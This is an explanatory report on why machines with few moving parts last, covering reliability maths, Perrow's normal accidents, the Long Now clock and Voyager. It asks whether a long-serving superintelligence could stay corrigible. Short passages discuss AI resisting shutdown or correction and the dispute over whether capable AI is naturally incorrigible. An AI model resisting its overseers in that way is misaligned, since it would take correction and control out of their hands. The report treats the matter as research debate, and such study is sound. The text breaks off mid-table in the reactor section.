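# Few moving parts as a rule for lasting machines, and whether a useful superintelligence can follow it

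## What is the rule of few moving parts, and why ask it of a superintelligence?

The rule of few moving parts is the engineering principle that a machine that has to work for a very long time should have as few parts as possible that can fail, and should need as little as possible from outside itself. A stone bridge follows this rule. The shape and weight of its stones hold it up, so it needs no motor, power or signal, and it would stay standing even if everyone who knew how to build it died. A lift can take people to the twelfth floor, which a bridge cannot do, but it needs a motor, ropes, brakes, doors, a controller and electricity, and it stops when almost any one of these fails. Clocks differ in the same way. A typical caesium clock lasts no more than 20 years, according to Scientific American, while the Long Now Foundation wants its slow mechanical clock to keep time for 10,000 years.

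The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a "simplified safety system" as one that does its work with the minimum number of components and relies as little as possible on support systems. Programmers have a similar rule. Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter for the engineers who keep the company's services running, opens with a line from the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare: "The price of reliability is the pursuit of the utmost simplicity." The practical reason, according to a second Google chapter also called *Simplicity*, is that simple software breaks less often and is quicker to fix.

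A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes systems that might run hundreds of times faster than people and do the work of whole companies or nations. Suppose people built such a system to serve them in medicine, research and government for centuries. It would have to stay useful all that time, and it would also have to stay corrigible, which means that it does not resist when its human overseers correct, change or shut it down. Few machines have served that long, and software seldom goes a year without a change. If civilisation came to depend on one such machine, its builders would face the same problem as bridge-builders, and they could ask whether the rule of few moving parts would help them too.

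### What counts as a moving part

"No moving parts" is a poor test if taken literally, as nuclear engineers found when they used it to draft a definition of passive safety equipment at a 1988 meeting in Västerås, Sweden. The draft needed a footnote listing possible exceptions, including rupture discs, check valves and some solid-state electronics. The group agreed that a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, was passive even though it moves. Some members would not call a check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction, passive, mainly because they doubted that it was reliable enough. The drafters eventually decided that the definition should cover how a component works and that reliability should be treated separately. They replaced the motion test with one based on whether the component needs any external input.

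A passive mechanism works by gravity, shape, material or another natural effect, without power, signals or operators. The IAEA glossary grades passivity in four steps. In the highest grade, neither solid parts nor fluids move, as with the metal cladding around nuclear fuel. In the second, only a fluid moves, as when warm water rises and cools a reactor by natural circulation. In the third, the process itself pushes mechanical parts, as in check valves and relief valves. The lowest grade allows an outside signal to start the process, provided that stored energy, such as a battery or a raised tank of water, then drives it. The glossary also warns that passive devices are not necessarily reliable, since they can still crack or corrode, and that active controls allow more precise action in an emergency. WENRA (2018), the association of western European nuclear regulators, found that international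 standards still had no clear definition of a passive system and called the 1991 wording "quite flexible".

A computer chip has no moving parts in the everyday sense, but it is active by the IAEA's test because it constantly needs power and signals. Software fails because something changes, since code does not wear out. Google's engineers write that a software system can be perfectly stable only if nobody edits the code, the hardware and libraries (ready-made code that a program uses) never change, and no new users arrive.

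For AI, the phrase therefore needs a wider meaning. This report uses "moving part" to mean any component that must keep working and can fail or change, which is a working definition rather than an established engineering term. It covers software components, stored memory and outside services as well as fans and disks. A current AI system is built around a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of learned numbers that researchers call weights. The software around the network, called a harness, gives the model its memory, tools and instructions. A file of weights that nobody alters counts as one moving part, because it can still become corrupt. If the system keeps learning, its weights change as it works, so counting them as one part understates how much is changing. Self-modification means a system changing its own code, weights or stored memory. It is one obvious way that value drift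 can happen, which is gradual, unintended change in what a system aims at.

A dependency is anything outside a system that the system needs in order to work, such as power, spare parts, new chips or trained people. The bridge has almost no dependencies, while an AI in a data centre has very many.

A series system fails as soon as any one of its parts fails, and a lift with one motor, one controller and one power supply is close to that. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, defines the reliability of a unit as the probability that it survives beyond a given time. The hazard rate is the chance that the unit fails in the next moment, given that it has survived so far. The handbook uses that term only for things that nobody repairs and counts the failures of repairable machines differently, which will matter for any system with a maintenance crew. Redundancy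 means having more copies of a part than the machine needs, so that some can fail. Lifts, for example, usually hang from several ropes when fewer would hold the car. But if all the ropes came from one bad batch of steel, they might all fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent parts.

### Three things called complexity

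The rule asks for simplicity, so it matters what complexity means, and people use that word inconsistently. *Complex* (Nolan, 2020), a short piece for reliability engineers, points out that software engineers use the word in several ways, none of them quite what systems engineers mean by it. *Three Perspectives on Complexity* (2016) reports that no single definition has won general acceptance. It repeats the physicist Seth Lloyd's way of sorting measures of complexity, by how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is. For lasting machines, it is more useful to divide complexity slightly differently, into the number of parts, how tightly the parts affect one another, and the length of the description.

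The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts. By that count a car is more complex than a bicycle, as Standish (2008) notes in *Concept and Definition of Complexity*, but so is a pile of sand, which is not complex in a way that matters to an engineer because the grains are alike and their order does not matter. Standish adds that what counts as a part is always partly a convention. This also applies to the AI parts list above, since counting each weight separately would give billions of parts for a file that an engineer copies in one operation.

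A double pendulum, one rod hinged to the end of another, is the reverse of the sand pile. It has only two parts, and its equations fit on a page, but the rods disturb each other so strongly that the pendulum's swing soon becomes impossible to predict. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, had this second kind of complexity in mind when he described complex systems as large numbers of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". An assembly line has many stations but little of this complexity. *Accidents, Normal* uses it as the model of a linear system, where a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with the rest.

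In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow divided interaction further, into complexity and tight coupling. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, explains that a system is complex in Perrow's sense when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do, and tightly coupled when a process, once begun, has to finish within a certain time. The agency says that many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

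Counting parts can badly understate how much they interact. *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems and Implications on System Architecture* (Sinha and de Weck, 2013) compares an older jet engine design with a newer geared one. Its complexity score is the total difficulty of the components plus the total difficulty of the connections, with thela­tter multiplied by a number for how the connections are arranged. Arrangement alone can change that number considerably, from 4.9 for a star, with every part joined to one hub, to 6.83 for a branching tree with as many parts and links. The newer engine had 73 components to the older one's 69, an increase of 6 per cent, but its connections rose from 269 to 361, or 34 per cent, and its overall score was 40 per cent higher. The exact score deserves some caution, since experts rated the components by judgement and the method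 treated all connections as equally difficult for want of data.

The way parts are arranged can also help. Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished one falls to pieces whenever he has to put it down. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then combines those into groups of ten, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on. If an interruption comes once in every hundred parts, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, by Simon's rough estimate. The parable is about building watches, not keeping them running, but it suggests that the number of parts alone is a poor guide to how long a machine will last.

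Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A stone slab carved with a million random digits has one part and no interactions, but its description length is very high because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can reproduce them. The sand pile and the pendulum have short descriptions. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* cautions that Kolmogorov's measure, whatever its historical importance, is not good for analysing real complex systems. The measure also ignores the work of running the program, which matters for machines because a short description can still need a lot of machinery to put it to use. Standish compares an almanac of tide tables with the equations of motion for the Earth, Moon and Sun. The equations are far shorter and contain the same information, but a sailor who has only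 the equations must do a great deal of calculation to learn when the tide turns.

### Three ways for a machine to last

"Lasting" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a machine still runs, that it still does its job, or that it still does what its overseers want. An ordinary machine can last in one sense but not another. A town-hall clock that loses an hour a week still runs but no longer does its job. When the railways brought standard time to British towns in the nineteenth century, a clock that kept perfect local solar time still did the job its makers gave it, but the townspeople wanted it to show standard time so they could catch their trains.

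A superintelligence could fail in the same way with far worse results. It might run for five hundred years, lose none of its ability, and pursue goals that nobody alive wants. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether AI could make institutions that last for millions of years, treats several of these problems separately: preserving a record of values, building AI that acts on them, preventing drift as the AI learns, and withstanding disruption from outside. It argues that with digital error correction, a mistake in the record would be extremely unlikely even over millions of years. But perfect preservation is not quite what a servant needs, because if the overseers' great-grandchildren change their minds, an AI that faithfully keeps the first generation's wishes will fail in the same way as the solar clock.

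Corrigibility is supposed to close that gap, because a corrigible system lets its present overseers change it. Nayebi (2026) restates five criteria for it from earlier work by Soares and colleagues. The first and most basic is that the agent willingly shuts down when someone presses the button. Whether a highly capable AI can be corrigible is disputed. An essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it works against the machinery that makes a mind generally capable. *Corrigibility Transformation* agrees that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with alternatives, but offers a way to construct a corrigible version of nearly any goal without sacrificing performance. The rule of few moving parts has no direct bearing on this dispute, because fewer parts may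 help a machine keep running, but a machine with very few parts could still resist its overseers.

### The argument under test

The doubt about a lasting superintelligence can be put in four steps.

1. Machines that last are simple: they have few moving parts and few dependencies.
2. A useful superintelligence cannot be simple.
3. Competition punishes those who build less capable systems, so builders will not give up capability for the sake of simplicity.
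4. It is therefore doubtful that anyone will build a superintelligence that is both useful and lasting.

The word "simple" occurs in the first two steps and may not mean the same thing in both. In step one, it refers to parts and dependencies. People who defend step two often have in mind how much a broadly competent system must know, which is closer to description length. If the two senses differ, the conclusion does not follow unless someone shows that a system with a long description also has many moving parts. The carved slab is an exception, because it has a long description without many moving parts.

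Engineers who build for long service accept step one. Perrow offers another reason to accept it, which is that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accidents. People who argue for error correction and repair dispute this step. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes to keep an AI-run institution stable by storing copies in many places, often resetting systems to a well-tested state, and letting many slightly different AIs vote on what to do. Nearly all of these measures add parts. The essay claims only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it, and the claim depends on people first learning how to give an AI the intended values.

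Aguirre disputes steps two and three. He argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. His alternative is tool AI, which answers or advises while people decide and act. An agent chooses and carries out actions itself over many steps. Aguirre argues that people can get most of what they want from AI without building a superintelligence, so a useful system need not have everything step two assumes. He does not claim that a superintelligence could be simple. He thinks the competitive race is real, but that governments can stop it through legal caps on computing power and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. He considers the caps enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

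The opposing camp argues that agents will outcompete tools, because a company that lets its AI act will get more done than a rival whose AI waits for a person to approve each step. They say the same of armies and governments. They usually accept step two as well, and rely mostly on step three.

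## Why do machines with fewer parts tend to last longer, and when does the rule fail?

The claim that lasting machines have few moving parts rests on a short piece of probability. Suppose that a machine has two parts, that it stops if either one fails, and that each part has a 0.9 chance of surviving the year. Out of 100 such machines, the first part will survive in about 90, and the second will survive in about nine tenths of those, which leaves 81 machines running. A third part of the same quality would leave 73. In general, when a series system has n parts that fail independently of one another, its reliability R is the product of theirs:

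R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

By this formula, a chain is usually weaker than its weakest link, because the other links can break too.

Engineers often call the formula Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German aircraft designer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1s all exploded at launch or came down too soon, even though their makers had tried to use high-quality parts, and Lusser then worked out the product rule. This account may not be fully reliable, because it places the V-1 in Wernher von Braun's group, which built the V-2 rocket. Lusser's employer, the aircraft company Fieseler, developed the V-1. After the war Lusser moved to the United States and ran the reliability section at von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama. The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, by a reporter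 who interviewed Lusser in the mid-1950s, quotes his view that "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong.

American engineers soon applied the rule to Project Mercury, the first US programme to put people in space. *Man-Rating the Machines*, a chapter of a NASA history, gives the reliability goals that the capsule's manufacturer set in 1959 for each stage of a flight: 0.7917 for the launch, 0.9890 for the time in orbit, 0.9946 for braking and 0.9992 for re-entry. They multiply to 0.7781 for the whole mission. Nearly all the risk was in the rocket, so even a perfect capsule would have raised the total only to 0.79. John French, who began the reliability studies for NASA's Mercury team, thought such figures might mislead the naive into trusting the third or fourth decimal place.

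### A hundred years without repair

Suppose that each part of a machine has a 0.9999 probability of surviving any given year, and that nobody repairs anything. A machine with 10 parts lasts a century only if every part survives all 100 years, so its chance is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.90. Larger machines have a much lower chance by the same calculation.

| Parts | Chance of surviving 1 year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Average time to first failure |
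|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | about 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 1 year |

The 10,000-part machine has almost no chance of lasting the century. To give it the same 0.90 chance as the 10-part machine, its builder would have to cut each part's yearly chance of failure from one in 10,000 to about one in 10 million.

A dependency lowers a machine's chance of lasting just as another part would. If the 10-part machine needs a special oil, and there is an even chance that someone will still make that oil in a hundred years, the machine's chance of lasting that long drops from 0.90 to 0.45.

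### How the risk changes with age

In the example, each part has a constant hazard rate λ, meaning that its chance of failing in any year is the same however old it is. Its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). In a series system the hazard rates add up, so a machine with n identical parts has a hazard rate of nλ. A builder can therefore make the machine last longer by reducing either n or λ, and a tenfold cut in either has the same effect.

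Many real parts age less evenly. NIST describes a "bathtub" curve, in which the hazard rate is high at first, drops over some weeks or months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and rises as materials wear out. IEEE's *Failure Rate* attributes the early failures to manufacturing defects and assembly errors, the middle ones to outside stresses and unexpected events, and the late ones to fatigue, corrosion and decay. Builders can avoid many early failures by running parts for a while before putting them into service. NASA does this with off-the-shelf components, according to *Lessons from NASA*.

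Wear-out matters more the longer a machine has to last. In an example from NIST, the hazard rate of a car fuel pump rises with use, and about 30 per cent of the pumps fail within five years. Only 6 per cent would still work after twenty years, compared with 24 per cent if the hazard rate were constant and gave the same five-year result. The hundred-year calculations above are therefore too optimistic for any part that wears.

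Not everything seems to wear out, though. In 1978 F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap published a study of equipment at United Airlines. Only 4 per cent of the items followed the bathtub curve, and 89 per cent showed no wear-out period, according to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*. WBDG, a guide for building engineers, quotes their conclusion that replacing equipment at some maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate". Replacement can even do harm, because manufacturing defects show up when a part is new. But the airline's records covered only the working life of an airliner, and an item that shows no wear in that time could still wear out in a century.

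Passive designs can lower the failure rate of each part, λ, as well as the number of parts, n. Rubbing surfaces wear, and transmission bearings eventually fail however well they are made, according to Reliability Analytics' *Bathtub Curve*. Replacing a bearing with a part that bends slightly, where the design allows it, removes the rubbing and the need for oil. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions and the slow movement of atoms that ruin many electronic parts. NIST models this with the Arrhenius equation, in which time to failure is proportional to e^(ΔH/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and ΔH is the energy needed to start the damaging process. For a process with a ΔH of 0.5 electronvolts, a part at 25°C lasts 133 times as long as the same part at 125°C. A machine that does less work and makes less heat may therefore need no fan, and its remaining parts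 fail less often.

### Failures with a shared cause

All of these sums assume that parts fail independently, and builders who add spare parts rely heavily on that assumption. If a plant needs only one of its two pumps, and each has a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year, independent failures would disable both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a mistake in their common design, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the shared cause. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

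Shared causes of failure make a series system more reliable than it would be if its parts failed independently. If a machine needs two parts that each survive with probability 0.9, it survives with probability 0.81 when they fail independently, but 0.9 when they only ever fail together. The series law therefore slightly underestimates reliability when failures share a cause, while calculations that treat spare parts as independent greatly overestimate it.

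Software is especially prone to this, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two units to measure its motion, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same program, reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number in the program grew too large for the space set aside for it. Both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, although neither had a worn or broken part. The rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off.

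### Accidents without a culprit part

A machine with n parts has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs of parts, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 10,000 parts make almost 50 million. In a well-designed machine, the parts in most pairs never affect each other. In the newer jet engine that Sinha and de Weck analysed, at most about one in seven of the possible pairs had a direct link. But heat, vibration, fire and confused operators can link parts that the design doesn't connect, and the number of possible combinations of three or more failures grows even faster than the number of pairs.

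Perrow built his argument about accidents on such combinations. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not deliver any because someone had left two valves shut after maintenance. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. A control room light went out, showing only that the valve had been signaled to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Misled by a high water level in one vessel, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but a list of parts and their hazard rates would not have shown how the faults would combine.

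Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were built into systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however rare they might be. He also thought that these systems need to be managed in two contradictory ways. People on the spot must be free to work out what is happening when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires strict procedures from the top. Some rocket engineers had a similar worry about safeguards. According to *Man-Rating the Machines*, Fred Brandner, who proposed an emergency detection system for Mercury's Redstone rocket, thought it "actually unsafe to clutter up the missile" with sensors. He chose to monitor only the rocket's attitude and rotation, its electrical supply, and the pressure in its engine.

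The main reply to Perrow came from a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control, nuclear power stations and US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier's flight deck is about as complex and tightly coupled as a workplace can be, yet serious accidents were far rarer than Perrow's theory seemed to imply. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported small mistakes before they grew. The crews also got around Perrow's contradiction by following rank in routine work but letting whoever knew most about a problem take charge when something went wrong. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations.

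The two sides are hard to test against each other, because Perrow gave no rate at which normal accidents should happen, and a long run without disaster may be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of US nuclear weapons, which have never exploded by accident, and found enough near misses to side largely with Perrow. The Berkeley work is encouraging for machines that have to last, because it shows that people can run a complex system safely for decades. But they can do so only with a large, well-trained crew, and builders of lasting machines try to avoid depending on one.

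### Machines that gained parts and lasted longer

The computer chip is the strongest counterexample to the rule of few moving parts. ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and even after its operators had learned to look after it, a tube failed roughly every two days. By the series law, the average tube would have lasted about 100 years, so ENIAC failed often because it had so many tubes, not because the tubes were poor. Today a single chip can hold tens of billions of transistors and run for ten years without trouble. If a chip needs 10 billion transistors to work and has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the decade, each transistor can have only about a one in a trillion chance of failing in that time.

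Chip makers achieved this by removing causes of failure. A vacuum tube has a hot filament that burns out, and each tube needs its own socket and wiring. A transistor has no filament, and chip makers print billions of them together, along with most of their connections. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* reports that 60 to 75 per cent of the tubes in communications equipment were failing, and that this helped prompt the development of transistors and eventually memory chips. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* also treats the unreliable tube as the catalyst for reliability engineering. Chips contain some spare circuits, so the series law does not describe them exactly, but the spares would help little if ordinary transistors failed as often as tubes.

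The counterexample is weaker if a whole chip counts as one part, which is often reasonable because engineers replace it as a unit. NIST puts the failure rate of memory chips in the range of parts per million per thousand hours. The part in the worked example, with its 0.9999 chance of surviving a year, fails at about 11 parts per million per thousand hours. A chip can therefore be about as reliable as that part, and a machine built from 10,000 such chips would be about as unreliable as the machine in the example. A chip that works for ten years also may not last a hundred. Reliability Analytics finds no short-term wear-out in semiconductors "except for perhaps electromigration", in which an electric current slowly shifts the metal atoms in a chip's wiring, but such slow processes could matter a good deal over a century.

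Jet engines improved in much the same way. The Junkers Jumo 004, which powered a German fighter in 1944, lasted only about 10 to 25 hours. Germany was short of nickel and chromium, so Junkers made the hottest parts from ordinary steel coated with aluminium. A modern airliner's engine has many more parts, including a computer to control it, and often runs for more than 10,000 hours before it has to come off the wing for an overhaul. One reason is that manufacturers cast many turbine blades as a single crystal of metal, without the internal boundaries along which hot metal slowly stretches and cracks. But the jet's success partly supports the rule, because the piston engines that jets replaced had heavy parts that stopped and reversed direction thousands of times a minute, whereas the main parts of a jet engine spin. Airline mechanics also inspect engines constantly, which does much to make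 them last.

These cases fit the series law. The hazard rate of the whole machine is nλ, so a builder can add parts and still lower it by cutting λ by a larger factor than n grows. Car makers also had to cut λ as n grew. *Man-Rating the Machines* quotes a car executive who counted 232 critical parts in a 1927 car and 688 in a 1959 one. With parts of 1927 quality, the executive said, the newer car would have had only an even chance of running. On the same assumptions, the older car would have had about a 79 per cent chance, and the newer car could match that only if each of its parts failed about a third as often.

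Better parts get expensive, however. *Component Failure Effect on Systems* (Parkhill and Pauperas, 1963) observed that engineers had at first gained a lot of reliability for little money by improving every part, but that costs rose exponentially as the parts got better. NASA guidance on building reliable computers recommends using standard parts, running them below their rated voltage and speed, and screening every one. None of this helps much if the design is wrong, and *Lessons from NASA* attributes more component failures to design errors than to any other cause. Builders therefore have to know how their machine is likely to fail, and they learn much of this from the failures of earlier machines.

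The Moon rockets show how far such knowledge can go. *Stages to Saturn*, Roger Bilstein's history for NASA (1980), reports that officials expected half of the first ten Saturn I rockets to fail. None did, and neither did any of the 22 Saturns launched later. Lusser's formula was right, but he had underestimated how good the parts and designs could become. The Saturn record is a little generous, because it counts as a success a 1968 test of the Saturn V in which two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Even 32 clean successes would have been compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent. Each rocket also had to work for only a few hours.

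### What the law takes for granted

The series law assumes that the machine's job stays the same. NIST leaves it to the engineer and the customer to define failure, and the calculation holds only while they keep to that definition. When Lusser returned to Germany in 1959, the West German air force was turning the F-104 Starfighter, an American fighter, into an all-purpose aircraft. According to The American Spectator, he predicted that the planes would fail because they could not meet the new demands, and many crashed.

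The rule also assumes that the builder knows what conditions the parts will face. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4's flight path. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, an early paper on missile testing, argued that a missile faces so many stresses at once that laboratory tests could not practically establish its reliability, and that engineers should estimate it from test flights. Builders cannot test a machine meant to last for centuries this way, because the test would take centuries. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat or high voltage, but only for kinds of damage they already know about.

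Finally, the rule assumes that the parts keep the design engineers measured. NASA chose the Redstone for Mercury partly because it had a good record. Von Braun's team then modified it to carry a passenger safely, partly by simplifying it. They removed its upper stages and replaced an advanced autopilot with an older one. According to *Man-Rating the Machines*, the number of changes threatened to reach about 800, enough to make the old record worthless as evidence. A machine that learns or rewrites its own code could lose its record in the same way every time it changes. If it changed every week, engineers would need to run about five million identical copies for that week to confirm a yearly failure rate of one in 10,000 from just ten failures. Any flaw in the new version would be in every copy.

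## What have the longest-serving machines relied on?

Builders cannot test a machine for centuries, so they have to learn from the machines that have lasted so far, or from people who have thought hard about the problem, such as Danny Hillis. Hillis designed supercomputers in the 1980s, and around 1990 he began planning the 10,000-year clock that the Long Now Foundation later took up.

### A clock for 10,000 years

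Hillis started from five principles, which the Long Now Foundation published with the rules he drew from them. With occasional maintenance, the clock should show the correct time for 10,000 years. People with Bronze Age technology should be able to maintain it, and anyone who looks at it closely should be able to see how it works. Later generations should be able to improve it. The same design should work at any size, from a table-top model to a monument.

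Hillis's rules for making the clock last were to run it slowly, avoid sliding friction, keep it clean and dry, and not tempt thieves. To make it easy to maintain, he asked for familiar materials, spare parts that are easy to make, and a manual. He also told builders to separate functions, provide simple interfaces and expect restarts. His rules don't include using few parts. *Time for the future* (Physics Today, 2012) describes a plan for a clock with roughly 10,000 parts.

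Several of the rules work by making each part fail less often. At one tick every ten seconds, the clock will tick about 32 billion times in 10,000 years. An ordinary mechanical watch, at eight ticks a second, would tick that many times in about 125 years. The clock's bearings are ceramic and turn so slowly that they need no oil, which would dry out or collect grit. Ceramic also won't fuse the way metal parts can in very slow machines, where they rest against each other for centuries. Inside the clock's mountain in Texas, the temperature stays at about 13°C all year, so nothing freezes and thaws. The Long Now Foundation thinks surroundings often matter more than materials, noting that wooden staves, papyrus and leather sandals have survived for 5,000 years in the right conditions.

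Separating the functions is also meant to stop one failure from spreading. The pendulum keeps time whether or not anyone is there, but the dials and bells move only when a visitor winds them, so a broken bell doesn't have to stop the clock. Hillis told Scientific American that if the clock does stop, people could work out how to restart it even after a century, because the mechanism is open to view.

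Hillis added parts to his clock so that it would stay accurate much longer than a pendulum alone would. He considered more than a dozen sources of time, including water flow, tides and radioactive decay, and found that none would do on its own. A pendulum runs steadily but drifts, so he used the noon sun to correct it. The noon sun does not drift, once the clock allows for known changes in the Earth's orbit and rotation, but clouds can hide it. Physics Today reports that the sun could disappear for a century and the clock would then recover by five minutes for every clear day.

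The series law shows how little the clock could depend on good parts alone. Suppose that it needs all 10,000 parts, that each has the same constant hazard rate λ, and that nobody repairs anything. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years,

e^(−10,000 × 10,000 × λ) = 0.9

which makes λ about one in a billion per year. Each part could fail only about once in a billion years. Even if just 100 of the parts were essential to keeping time, each could fail only about once in ten million years, and no test could confirm that.

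Human upkeep makes part failures manageable. If each part fails on average once in 10,000 years, the clock will have about one failure a year, which a caretaker who has the manual and can make the spare part can fix without much trouble. The design therefore depends on generous margins, inspection and repair. Bronze Age repairers may not be able to do all of this. They could clean the clock, wind it and perhaps cut a rough gear, but they could not make its ceramic bearings, titanium parts or sapphire window.

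People would also have to care about the clock. The foundation regards people as a bigger danger than corrosion: "If something becomes unimportant to people, it gets scrapped for parts", while something too important becomes a symbol that somebody eventually destroys. Hillis at first preferred a clock that people would have to wind, because winding it would make them feel responsible for it. The later design can keep its pendulum going for 500 years using air heated by the sun, but visitors still have to wind it for it to keep ringing its bells and showing the time.

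The clock has no service record yet. It first set itself by the sun at noon on the summer solstice of 2025. By summer 2026 Hillis had handed it over to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who paid for most of it. Bezos's team still has to add some displays and finish final checks before the public can visit.

### Voyager after 49 years

NASA launched the two Voyager probes in 1977 to fly past Jupiter and Saturn. It had decided that a spacecraft able to last for a four-planet mission would cost too much. According to NASA's *Planetary Voyage*, engineers built the probes to last five years. In November 2026 both were still sending radio signals to Earth, although Voyager 1's signal no longer carried any data.

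A machine's planned life is usually the minimum its builders will accept, so outlasting it tenfold is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that NASA wanted each probe to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years. If the yearly risk of failure stayed constant, a probe would last 47 years on average and have about a 36 per cent chance of reaching 49. John Casani, who managed the project until launch, said nobody had designed the probes to last 30 or 40 years: "we designed them not to fail."

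The Voyager spacecraft have lasted largely because they were built with extra parts. NASA's *Still Kickin' Since the '70s* quotes the current project manager, Suzanne Dodd, as saying that nearly everything on board has a duplicate, and that the second spacecraft is a further one. Voyager 2's main radio receiver failed in April 1978, less than eight months after launch, and every command since then has gone through the backup. The backup cannot tune itself to the incoming signal, so engineers have to work out which frequency it will receive. With only one receiver, Voyager 2 would have had fewer parts, but NASA would have lost control of it before it reached Jupiter.

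The power supply follows the rule of few moving parts much more closely. Each probe carries three generators, in which metal junctions turn some of the heat from decaying plutonium into electricity. The generators have no moving parts and have run without repair since 1977, but nobody can refuel them. The heat from plutonium-238 halves about every 88 years, and is now about 68 per cent of its original level. The junctions degrade too, and each probe loses about 4 watts of electrical power a year.

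Everything else has needed people. In November 2023 Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data, and engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) traced the fault to one memory chip in one of its three computers. They couldn't replace the chip, and no other free space in the memory was large enough for the code it had held. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes how they split the code into sections, stored these wherever they would fit, and corrected every reference to the old location. Each command took 22½ hours to reach the probe, and the reply took just as long. The probe returned to normal science work in June 2024.

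By 2026 the Voyager probes' main shortage was power. Voyager 1's power dropped unexpectedly during a routine roll on 27 February, and engineers feared that another drop would make the probe shut down components by itself. On 17 April they turned off an instrument that had measured charged particles almost without a break since launch. They left a small half-watt motor running in it so that they could use the instrument again if they ever found the power. According to NASA, two of the ten original instruments were then still working on Voyager 1, and three of ten on Voyager 2. The scientists and engineers had agreed years earlier on the order in which they would shut down parts of the spacecraft.

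In a bolder step they called the "Big Bang", they then turned off three devices and turned on three that used less power, all at the same moment. Scientific American's *NASA’s Voyager 2 survives daring ‘big bang’ maneuver* lists the three turned off as an old tape recorder and two heaters. Almost every device on board now serves as a heater, so turning one off saves power but may freeze something nearby. If the fuel in the thin pipes freezes, the probes lose their thrusters and cannot keep their antennas pointed at Earth. The designers had never expected this, so they put no temperature sensors on the coldest stretches of pipe. The engineers had to rely on models and on trial runs in May and June.

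The swap worked on Voyager 2 in July. NASA expects it to keep the probe's three instruments running for at least another year, and the team hopes for two. Voyager 1 followed in early September, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). In October, its signal disappeared for two days and came back before anyone had sent a command. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the probe had automatically switched to the spares. On 14 November, NASA noticed that data had stopped again. Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, reports that NASA was still looking for the cause on 27 November.

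Voyager therefore depends heavily on Earth for very large antennas, engineers who understand 1970s computers (some have come out of retirement to help), and 5 to 7 million dollars a year. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, adds that NASA has begun to reconsider how readily it extends old missions, because the money could go to new ones. The next failure may also come from a simple part. Joe Westlake, who runs the NASA division in charge of the probes, worries less about power than about a diaphragm in a fuel tank, which is breaking up and could clog the thrusters.

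### Cooling a reactor without pumps

Nuclear engineers have tried harder than most other engineers to replace machinery with natural effects. A reactor keeps making heat after it shuts down because the used fuel is still decaying. One that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat while running still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and more than 10 megawatts a day later. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts. Most plants use pumps, which need electricity, and a bad enough accident may cut off the supply.

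The IAEA's four grades of passivity, labelled A to D, are easier to understand through examples of reactor equipment. Most of the examples here come from *Considerations on the performance and reliability of passive safety systems* (2016) by IRSN, the institute that then advised the French government on nuclear safety.

| Grade | What moves | What starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
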